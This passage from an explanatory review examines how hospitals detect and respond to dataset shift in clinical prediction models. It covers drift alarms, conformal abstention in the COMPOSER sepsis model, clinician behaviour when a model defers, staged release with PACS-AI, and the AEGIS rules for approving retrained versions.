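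Subasri and colleagues tried two ways to restore performance. Transfer learning starts from a model trained elsewhere and adjusts it to the target hospital, in this case by retraining only the last layer of the network. Continual learning keeps updating the model while it is in use.

Training on all seven hospitals together raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community data raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is well within the margin of error. Adjusting a model trained on the same type of hospital helped everywhere except at one site, which did best when the researchers left another hospital's data out of the training. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse for academic hospitals, so a bigger dataset is not always better for a particular hospital.

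To test continual learning, the researchers simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best version used a p-value of 0.01 as the alarm limit and updated the model with the previous 60 days of data. That limit makes sense for daily checks, because it would produce five or six chance alarms over the period, compared with about 27 at a limit of 0.05.

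Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model they left unchanged, which is hard to believe. Since the AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had an AUROC of 0.56 at most. Yet in their test data from 2019 and 2020, the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the groups of diagnoses they describe. The 0.44 may be a misprint. They also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same months in which they measured the gain, which would make updating look better than it would be in practice.

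Retraining also requires waiting for outcomes. The detector can raise an alarm without data on who died, but that data is needed to update the model's risk estimates for the new patients. A hospital that wants to prevent harm in the meantime has to restrict the model's use or warn clinicians.

### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care organization, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model predicts whether a patient will be hospitalized within a year from 48 features, by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Clalit trained it on data from January 2018 to January 2019 and monitored the model's inputs once it was in use.

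In mid-2023 the monitor raised an alarm about lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks into the blood when tissue is damaged. Staff traced the alarm to a new LDH test kit that Clalit had introduced in March. The kit measured LDH on a different scale, so the readings changed although the patients' health had not. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025) describes the case and proposes a standard record of every use of a medical AI system, including its inputs, outputs and eventual outcomes.

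The shift was gradual because the model uses each patient's most recent result. A patient tested in February 2023 kept the old value until the next test, so the distribution continued to shift for 18 months. The alarm still came within months of the switch, whereas Clalit could not have had a full year of outcomes for the first affected predictions until March 2024.

To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%.

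Noori and colleagues call such errors clinically meaningful, but the shift seems to have done little harm. They found that the predicted risk changed by no more than one percentage point for about 99% of patients. A small change could still move a patient up or down the nurses' list, particularly if many patients had similar risks, but they don't report how many patients changed places or whether the model became less accurate.

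They acknowledge that the effect could have been much larger for a more important feature. In a logistic regression, the effect depends directly on the feature's weight. Suppose a new kit raises every result by one standard deviation, and a patient's correct risk is 10%.

| Weight of the feature | Risk with the new kit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would give the same result in all three cases, because it uses only the measurements. Unlike a logistic regression, Clalit's decision trees change their output only when a value crosses one of their cut-offs, which might explain why most patients' risks barely moved. A hospital can rerun its model with and without the changed feature, as Clalit's simulation did, to learn within a day or so, without needing outcomes, how much the predictions depend on it.

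### Harmless alarms and missed changes

Other cases confirm that a large change in inputs need not harm a model. An input monitor would have raised alarms about the veterans' risk score and the 2020 move between intensive care databases, but in both cases the models ranked patients nearly as well as before.

*KAISEN* (2026), which tests an outcome-based chart, recommends choosing the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and setting the limit with data from the hospital's own patients. This advice applies equally well to input monitors. But even a perfect limit would still allow alarms about real but harmless changes, because it would only prevent alarms caused by chance.

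Missed changes are more dangerous. In concept shift, the relation between features and outcome changes, but the features may stay the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most patients had been vaccinated. If the model doesn't use vaccination status, and 1,000 patients from before vaccination and 1,000 from afterwards have identical ages, blood tests and oxygen levels, comparing those features would show no change.

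| | Before vaccination | After vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths | 100 | 40 |
| Difference in inputs | – | None |
| Difference in predictions | – | None |

No input monitor could detect this change, however many patients it covered. Monitoring the predictions wouldn't help either, because a fixed model always gives the same risk for the same inputs. In practice, vaccination would probably change some of the inputs too, but an alarm about them would not show that the risk had fallen.

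Monitoring only a model's inputs can even lead to the wrong conclusion. With EuroSCORE, it would have shown that patients looked sicker, but not that fewer of them were dying.

For some faults, counting alerts works as well as a statistical test. A count would have revealed the rise in sepsis alerts at one of the German hospitals that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied, and the drop in flagged appointments at the Penn cancer clinics. Staff would still have needed outcomes to be sure that the cause was faulty alerts rather than a change in the patients.

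### Language models without a training population

Hospitals increasingly use large language models to summarize records, draft notes and answer questions. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that monitoring methods built for clinical prediction models don't suit language models. A sepsis model learns one task from a defined group of patients, so staff can check whether new patients differ from that group. A language model learns from an enormous and often undisclosed collection of text, so staff have no original patient population to compare new patients with. Most clinical tasks also probably fall outside that text.

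Kellogg and colleagues expect the performance of language models to vary between populations in ways that are hard to predict, and to depend on the wording of prompts, how current the model's knowledge is, and how staff use it. A vendor may also change the model without telling the hospital. An input monitor would not detect this, because the patients would not have changed.

The lack of a training population does not rule out input monitoring. Kore and colleagues compared recent X-rays with those from earlier months of use rather than with the training data, and a hospital could do the same with the records it gives a language model. It would need to choose a reference period in which clinicians had checked the model's answers. Kellogg and colleagues include changes in the input among the things to monitor, for example by tracking the length of the text.

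They also say that traditional models, unlike language models, always degrade after deployment. That is too strong, since most of the six German models maintained their performance for three or four years.

The proposal, capability-based monitoring, groups tasks by the ability they depend on, such as summarization, translation or extracting facts from notes. Staff would track errors for each ability across all tasks that use the same language model. Automated measures, including evaluation by a second language model, would screen large numbers of outputs, and people would review the flagged ones. The riskiest uses would still need their own monitoring.

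Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to write summaries of hospital stays, notes of clinic visits and discharge instructions. In each task, the model sometimes leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff combine the errors from all three tasks, they discover that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and they fix the problem in all three by shortening the input.

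The benefit of combining tasks depends on whether they share the fault. Suppose reviewers check 100 outputs a week from each task, and the usual omission rate is 1%. The sample size formula from the previous section gives these times for detecting a rise to 2%.

| Tasks with the fault | One faulty task monitored alone | All three monitored together |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
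| One | 10 weeks | 25 weeks |

Monitoring the tasks together detects a fault three times as fast if they share it, but takes more than twice as long if only one task has it. The unaffected tasks dilute the signal, just as a hospital's overall mortality hides a new group of patients. A hospital could track both combined and separate figures, but this would mean more tests and more false alarms.

So far the case for capability-based monitoring rests on reasoning. Kellogg and colleagues report no trial in which it found a fault sooner than monitoring each task separately, and they say researchers have yet to settle the list of abilities, the alarm limits and many of the automated measures. The judge models also need checking, because one as error-prone as the language models that labelled the head scan reports would raise so many false alarms that a rise in omissions from 1% to 2% would go unnoticed.

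## COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can decline to predict

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, checks each patient separately, whereas input monitors test patients in batches. Every hour it compares the patient's data with stored examples from its training data, and if the patient's data don't fit, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

COMPOSER ranked patients well by sepsis risk at two health systems, and fewer patients with sepsis died than expected after San Diego's emergency departments began using it. It is unclear how much declining to predict contributed to either result. The check that decides when the model should decline is also not guaranteed to reject an unfamiliar patient.

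### From measurements to a risk

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model built to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. The model uses 40 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age, and works in three steps.

The first step deals with missing and outdated measurements. The software carries the last known value forward but multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with time:

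$$f(\delta) = \frac{2}{1+e^{\alpha^2\delta/24}}$$

Here *δ* is the number of hours since the measurement, and *α* is a number the model learns for each variable. If *α* is 1, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. Because the values are standardized to an average of 0, an old result fades towards the average. A lactate two standard deviations above average would count as 1.1 standard deviations above after a day and 0.5 after two days.

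This weighting lets the model account for the age of a result without learning how often staff order tests. Sicker patients get more tests, but ordering habits differ between hospitals, so a model that relied on them might fail elsewhere. But the weighting also means that a patient with only old results starts to look average. The Penn cancer model similarly gave low risks to patients without recent blood tests.

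In the second step, a neural network compresses the patient's data into 40 numbers, and the software checks whether these fit the stored examples. If they do, another small network calculates the risk of sepsis in the third step. Otherwise the result is "indeterminate".

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

The check uses conformal prediction, a way of turning any measure of strangeness into a rule with a known error rate. Take 99 calibration patients, whom the developers kept out of the training, and one new patient. Each of the 100 gets a strangeness score. If 2 of the 99 calibration patients look at least as strange as the new one, the new patient's p-value is

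$$p = \frac{1+2}{99+1} = 0.03$$

A 5% rule rejects every patient with a p-value of 0.05 or less, so it rejects this one.

The guarantee requires the 100 patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new patient from the same population as the calibration patients is then equally likely to have any rank from strangest to most ordinary. The rule rejects a new patient who ranks among the five strangest, which has a 5 in 100 chance of happening, so it wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar patients, however poor the strangeness score is.

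An unfamiliar patient isn't exchangeable with the calibration patients, so the guarantee doesn't cover how often the rule rejects such patients. That rate depends entirely on the strangeness score, as three invented scores show.

| Strangeness score | Familiar patients rejected | Unfamiliar patients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the two groups well | 5% | 80% |
| A random number | 5% | 5% |
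| Rates unfamiliar patients as ordinary | 5% | 0% |

Conformal prediction therefore can't fix the detectors that failed on patient groups left out of training. In the 2023 benchmark on intensive care records, the best detection AUROC for unfamiliar admission types was 0.633. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of equal width, a rule that uses that detector and rejects 5% of familiar patients would reject only about 12% of unfamiliar ones.

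The 5% is also an average over all familiar patients. The rule could reject 3% of a group of 900 and 23% of a group of 100, and it would still reject 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. Mondrian conformal prediction avoids this by calculating p-values separately within each category, although someone has to choose the categories first. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* uses this method in a model that predicts death from sepsis, trained at a Boston hospital and tested on eICU data.

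### How COMPOSER departs from the textbook

COMPOSER has two sets of stored examples, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. It measures similarity by the angle between two lists of numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. A patient with low total similarity to a set is strange relative to it. COMPOSER makes a prediction if the patient's p-value is above 0.05 for either set. (Its formula leaves out the two 1s, which would give 2/99, or 0.02, in the example above.)

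The textbook guarantee does not apply to these sets because Shashikumar and colleagues did not draw them at random. They selected training examples by limiting how much data could be missing and how wrong the model's prediction could be. They tried different limits and kept those that gave the best F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalizes missed sepsis more than false alarms. Ordinary new patients are therefore not exchangeable with the examples they selected.

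COMPOSER marked roughly 20% of hourly predictions as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. The lowest rate in any group was 6.5%, so the rate exceeded the nominal 5% even for patients from the training hospitals.

This departure may make the check more useful. Because the developers considered the model's errors when making the selection, "indeterminate" can also mean that the model tends to be wrong about similar patients, which matters more to a hospital than novelty. But the developers could use only the errors they had seen at San Diego.

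### Results at San Diego and Emory

Shashikumar and colleagues trained the model on patients from San Diego, then tested it on other San Diego patients, including some from a later period, and on patients from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The six training and test groups included 515,720 patients in total.

| Patients tested | Number | With sepsis | AUROC | Sepsis patients with an alert | Correct alerts |
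|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care | 3,406 | 22.5% | 0.953 | 91.6% | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later | 3,596 | 20.4% | 0.953 | 92.3% | 35.5% |
| Emory intensive care | 45,812 | 17.3% | 0.925 | 91.3% | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency | 19,807 | 8.2% | 0.945 | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| San Diego emergency, later | 19,945 | 9.0% | 0.940 | 96.0% | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 330,299 | 4.4% | 0.938 | 90.5% | 13.4% |

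COMPOSER still ranked patients well by risk at Emory, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct there, partly because sepsis was rarer. Its AUROCs are not directly comparable with those of other sepsis models, because they were calculated on the assumption that the software stays silent for six hours after each alert and that an alert counts as correct up to 48 hours before sepsis.

The paper's main claim about false alarms comes from a comparison with an ordinary neural network. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for the network, a reduction of about 85%. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10 minutes. In Emory's emergency department, the reduction was 78%.

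But the network's published figures conflict. Only 3% of the hours in Emory's intensive care data counted as sepsis, and the network raised an alarm in 33% of the other hours. Even if it had also raised an alarm in every sepsis hour, only about 9% of its alarms would have been correct, but the paper reports 23%. Perhaps the researchers counted alarms differently when calculating the 33% and the 23%.

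COMPOSER's advantage over Epic's sepsis model depended on the unit. In San Diego's intensive care units, it produced 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency departments, where the hospital later deployed it, the false alarm rates were nearly equal (0.047 and 0.05), and a smaller share of COMPOSER's alerts was correct (21% compared with 36%). But its alerts came earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before clinicians ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's model.

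### Deployment in two emergency departments

Two emergency departments in San Diego began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses on December 7, 2022, after a silent trial in which doctors reviewed its output. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

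They fitted a statistical model to the earlier months and used it to estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER. This model accounted for season, longer trends, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. They also measured how often patients received the full sepsis bundle, a set of recommended steps that includes lactate tests, blood cultures, early antibiotics and fluids.

| | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed |
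|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would have been without the alerts (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. More than half of that difference comes from their statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. Some rise was plausible, because the alerts ran mostly through winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. But the forecast was based on less than two years of earlier data, and both winters in that period fell during the pandemic. The observed fall from 10.3% to 9.5% could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1.

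Deaths per day did not fall. They averaged about 0.74 before the launch and 0.75 afterwards, while patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. Winter may explain the extra patients, or the alerts may have inflated the sepsis count by prompting cultures and antibiotics. The possibility of such inflation also complicated the live test of Epic's newer model. Cases added this way would be milder and would lower the mortality rate without saving anyone. Patients' organ function and lactate at the onset of sepsis were similar in both periods, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind.

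The estimate of 22 lives saved also looks high given the number of alerts. COMPOSER sent 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 after the launch. If 20% were correct, as in the 2021 tests, they reached about 225 patients with sepsis. At the expected mortality of 11.4%, about 26 of these patients would have died, so the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of those 26 deaths. The estimate is easier to believe if the alerted patients were much sicker than average, if more of the alerts were correct, or if the launch also improved care for patients without an alert.

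The last possibility is realistic, because the hospital spent six months preparing its staff, and the nurses received training and regular feedback. Boussina and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of sepsis may have contributed. They know of no other improvement project in the same period, but both departments started using the alerts, so there was no comparison group. Mortality fell significantly only at the safety-net hospital.

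The improvement in treatment is more convincing, because the alerts affect treatment directly and the improvement occurred in both departments. The study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

### What abstention contributed

None of these comparisons isolates the benefit of abstention. The hospital introduced the model, the check, the nurse alerts and the training together. The network in the 2021 comparison lacked both the check and the time weighting, so either could explain COMPOSER's lower rate of false alarms.

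It is unclear from the Emory figures how much of COMPOSER's lower false alarm rate came from abstention. During intensive care hours without sepsis, the ordinary network raised an alarm 33% of the time and COMPOSER 9%. COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of these hours. Assuming rejected hours count as hours without an alarm, abstention could explain the whole difference if nearly all of them would otherwise have been false alarms. It would explain about a third if the rejected hours were typical, with false alarms at the usual 33% rate.

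Researchers could test the check directly on existing records by calculating the risk for every rejected hour and counting the false alarms and correct alerts that the check removed. It would also help to know how well the check works in the deployed version, because UC San Diego Health (2024) describes a model that monitors more than 150 variables, compared with 40 in the development paper.

### Patients left without a prediction

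Across the six groups, a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no prediction, because COMPOSER abstained, throughout the period when an alert would have counted as correct. Between 4% and 9.5% of them never had an alert, so most of the patients COMPOSER missed had received at least one low score. Their data had passed the familiarity check, and the model had then underestimated their risk.

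In their main results, Shashikumar and colleagues report rejection rates by hospital unit and by whether the patient had sepsis, but not by age, sex, race or diagnosis. The rates probably differ between those groups, because the developers chose the stored examples partly by how much data was missing. Patients with few measurements may have just arrived, or staff may consider them low-risk. They may also be getting less attention than they need, in which case they would lose a second chance of being noticed when the model abstains.

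The overall rejection rate can be low even when the rate for a rare group is much higher. Abstention protects rejected patients from unreliable scores, but if the alerts save lives, these patients also lose that benefit.

San Diego's nurses get an alert only when COMPOSER's risk score is above a threshold, so an indeterminate result and a low-risk result probably look the same to them. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that the software could recommend more laboratory tests for some of them.

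A newer version of the system gathers more information on borderline cases before deciding whether to alert. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) gave cases with a risk score between 0.5 and 0.75 to a language model that searched the doctors' notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 similar conditions. Among 1,746 emergency visits with at least one score above 0.5, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at about 72%. A silent trial on 754 later visits gave similar results.

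The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if sepsis was among the five most likely diagnoses, but they counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first. Some false alarms could therefore have gone uncounted. The method also searches the notes only when the score is borderline, so it wouldn't help an unfamiliar patient with a confident score of 0.05.

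Large language models have trouble deciding when to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of abstention in medical language models for not distinguishing between the possible next actions.

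### What clinicians do when a model abstains

Researchers who simulate abstention usually assume that a clinician who receives no prediction decides as well as one working without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

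Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only decisions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
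|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated despite the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose predictions they could see.

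Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the gap. Jabbour and colleagues did not report a significance test of the difference between 50% and 55%. The cases without a model always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors.

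The experiment favored abstention in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would hide more correct predictions and show more incorrect ones. But COMPOSER makes only one prediction at a time, so it wouldn't draw attention to one disease by hiding a prediction about another.

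There is little evidence on showing clinicians a model's uncertainty instead of withholding its prediction. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes two studies of telling clinicians how certain a model was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

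Clinicians seem to want to know when a model is uncertain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know." *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) found that understanding the model's uncertainty was central to whether clinicians trusted it.

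Physicians who trust a model more do not necessarily make better decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they were shown information about uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if physicians still notice when an outline is wrong.

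### The rejection rate as a warning

Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of indeterminate results each week or month, which wouldn't require outcomes, and review or retrain the model if it rises. In the hypothetical hospital from earlier sections, 10 of the 50 patients admitted each week belong to a new group. Suppose the model normally rejects 15% of patients at their first prediction. The sample size formula for monitoring deaths then gives these times for detecting the new group.

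| New patients rejected | All patients rejected | Patients needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28% | 70 | 2 |
| 40% | 20% | 430 | 9 |
| 25% | 17% | 2,580 | 52 |
| 15% | 15% | – | Never |

When the check flags most of the new patients as unfamiliar, the warning comes quickly, but in that case the check has already withheld most of the unreliable predictions. If it accepts new patients as readily as familiar ones, it provides neither protection nor a warning. A hospital therefore still needs to compare predictions with outcomes. San Diego does this every two weeks and also tracks the median of every input.

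COMPOSER's rejection rate has not had a demanding test as a warning of declining performance. Among intensive care patients without sepsis, the rate stayed between 24.6% and 27.8% across the two San Diego groups and Emory. A steady rate was appropriate because the model still ranked Emory's patients well, but this does not show that the rate would rise if performance fell. The development study's data end in February 2020, just before COVID-19 would have provided such a test.

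## Release, monitoring duties and rules for stopping a model

An alarm or a rising rejection rate protects patients only if someone has the job of acting on it. Hospitals that released models in stages have caught some faults before clinicians saw any predictions. Researchers have written rules for approving new versions and for updating models automatically, but have tested them mainly on old records. None of the American and European rules covered here sets a time limit for discovering that a model is failing a group of patients. Only the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring that a particular person have the power to switch a model off.

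### Staged release with PACS-AI

PACS-AI is open-source software that hospitals install on their own computers to run AI models on medical images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at five hospitals and an engineering school in Canada. The models interpret images instead of predicting risk from records, but a sepsis model could go through the same deployment steps.

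Every model has a readiness level. At R1 the software runs, at R2 the model has passed tests on internal data, at R3 it has passed tests on external data, and at R4 it has run on new patients. Only CathEF and DeepRV have reached R4. Both use X-ray video of the coronary arteries to estimate how well the heart pumps, CathEF for the left side and DeepRV for the right.

The first checks cover the models' files and software and involve no new patients. An audit of the files showed that the heart ultrasound software lacked necessary files, one model's information sheet named the wrong type of scan, and several trained models were missing. Kadoury and colleagues also found that different versions of PyTorch, a common programming library, processed images differently and changed the predictions. They now supply ten benchmark exams with each model, and a hospital must reproduce the original predictions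 on these exams before deployment. Without such a test, staff could easily mistake a software difference for dataset shift.

The model next runs on the hospital's archive, then in silent mode, before clinicians see its output. CathEF went through silent mode, clinical display and monitored use at heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa. In 207 patients, its AUROC for detecting a weakened left side of the heart was 0.84 or 0.90, depending on the cut-off. Kadoury and colleagues don't report results for silent mode and clinical display separately, so it is unclear what each stage contributed.

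Both models were weaker in patients whose heart attack began in the right coronary artery. DeepRV's AUROC was only 0.55 in those with a severe heart attack. That artery usually supplies the right side of the heart, so the model did little better than chance where right-sided failure is most likely. The overall results on severe heart attacks conflict, with an AUROC of 0.65 in a supplementary table and 0.83 in the prospective test on 82 patients. If 16 of those 82 had reduced function, the 95% interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.70 to 0.96, so a prospective test of that size provides little information about any subgroup.

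In monitored use at Montreal, the three angiography models received 607 jobs between June 6 and July 22, 2026, and completed 515. All 92 failures involved studies without a suitable video. In these cases, the platform did not run the model and displayed the reason. Clinicians can tell this simple form of abstention apart from a normal result.

Over 13 weeks, clinicians at Montreal rated 638 reports from all the models, and 78% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding that mattered clinically. The ratings covered only 15% of reports, and clinicians were more likely to review cases that the software had flagged or that looked wrong. Positive ratings are also a poor test of accuracy for a model like CathEF, because a clinician often can't judge the heart's pumping from the same video without an ultrasound scan.

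In PACS-AI, each model's label reports performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol. A model that breaches its limits has to pass silent-mode testing again, and the hospital rolls it back if the problem persists. Kadoury and colleagues do not specify how large a breach must be, set a deadline or say who makes the decision.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

AEGIS, a system from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, uses explicit limits to make such decisions. Researcher Farhad Abtahi said that most AI medical devices are locked after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and new tests, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each retrained version one of four decisions, with a separate alarm for the version already in use. The table gives the main limits for the paper's sepsis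 test.

| Output | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity (share of sepsis cases caught) below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first version's |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Approve | The version passes the other checks |
| Alarm about the version in use | It performs badly on the newest patients, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

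The drift score comes from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 features. The published values are consistent with the score being the share of features that differ significantly from the reference data. For example, 14 of 34 gives 0.41. The limits have a gap, because a score of 0.80 would lead to neither conditional approval nor a drift alarm. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their limits as illustrative.

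AEGIS was tested on intensive care records from a public sepsis dataset of 20,336 patients. After each batch of new data, a random forest was retrained and tested on the same 4,067 held-out patients.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | AUROC | Drift score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.92 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Second hospital | 0.809 | 0.92 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
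| 7 | Clean batch, but training data now include the second hospital | 0.702 | 0.92 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch | 0.824 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its AUROC was almost unchanged, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have released the model.

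The approval of version 8 is harder to defend. Version 8 caught slightly fewer cases than version 7, yet AEGIS approved it and sent version 7 for review. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, exceeding the tolerance of 0.015. Afdideh and colleagues attribute the approval to a deferral rule linked to the alarm, and argue that the case for deploying a new version is stronger when the old one is dangerous. That may be true if the new version is better on the patients whose data triggered the alarm, but results from the held-out patients can't show whether it is.

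The test was also less strict about differences between patient groups than about overall declines. Sensitivity differed by up to 0.12 between age groups or sexes without changing any decision, but an overall fall of 0.021 sent version 7 for review.

Afdideh and colleagues designed the later batches to produce particular outputs, so the table shows that the rules run as written, but not that they detect real problems. The model also used data from each patient's whole stay. Length of stay was among its most important features, although it is unknown until the stay ends.

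A separate test of the drift score used real differences between the two hospitals.

| Patients in the batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Second-hospital batches above the 0.30 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

At each batch size, none of the 100 batches from the original hospital crossed the limit. The scores separated the hospitals perfectly with 100 patients, so a lower limit would have worked with a fifth of the data. If staff at the invented hospital from earlier sections test the new group separately, they wait ten weeks for 100 patients and almost a year for 500. Even at 1,000 patients, no batch reached the 0.90 needed for a drift alarm, and the score does not detect concept shift.

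The brain tumor test used scans from 2,601 people and measured how closely a model's outline of the tumor matched an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. AEGIS raised an alarm at version 3 because the score on incoming scans had fallen from 0.748 to 0.745. With about 200 patients in a batch and a standard deviation of about 0.3, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so a fall of 0.003 is well within the variation expected by chance.

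AEGIS also required each new version to match the last approved one. It approved version 3 with a score of 0.690 on the held-out scans, then rejected version 8 with 0.723, because version 7 had reached 0.742. The rule sensibly prevents a worse version from replacing a better one, but a lucky score raises the threshold for every later version. With a tolerance slightly above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved all five versions it rejected from version 8 onwards.

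### Models that update themselves

A hospital can let software correct a model's predictions automatically instead of retraining the model and reviewing each version. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tested this on COVID-19 patients at 12 New York hospitals. They built three models from 7,346 patients admitted in the first weeks of the pandemic, then simulated their use on 25,677 patients admitted between late April 2020 and April 2022.

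The average gap between predicted and observed risk in the main model was 11.9 percentage points without updates and 1.6 with them. The AUROC stayed close to 0.76 either way. Mortality within 28 days had fallen from 23.0% to 10.9%, a difference of 12.1 points, so a wrong average risk probably accounts for nearly all of the error without updates.

The method Levy and colleagues preferred, logistic recalibration, changes only two numbers:

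$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>old</sub> is the original risk and *p*<sub>new</sub> the corrected one. If *b* is 1, this is the correction for label shift described earlier. For the fall in mortality above, it multiplies each patient's odds of death by about 0.41, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 15%. Changing *a* alone reduced the average gap to 2.1 points, almost as much as changing both. Retraining is riskier. When the researchers refitted their decision-tree model and reran its predictor selection, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.74, and its calibration was no better than with the simple correction.

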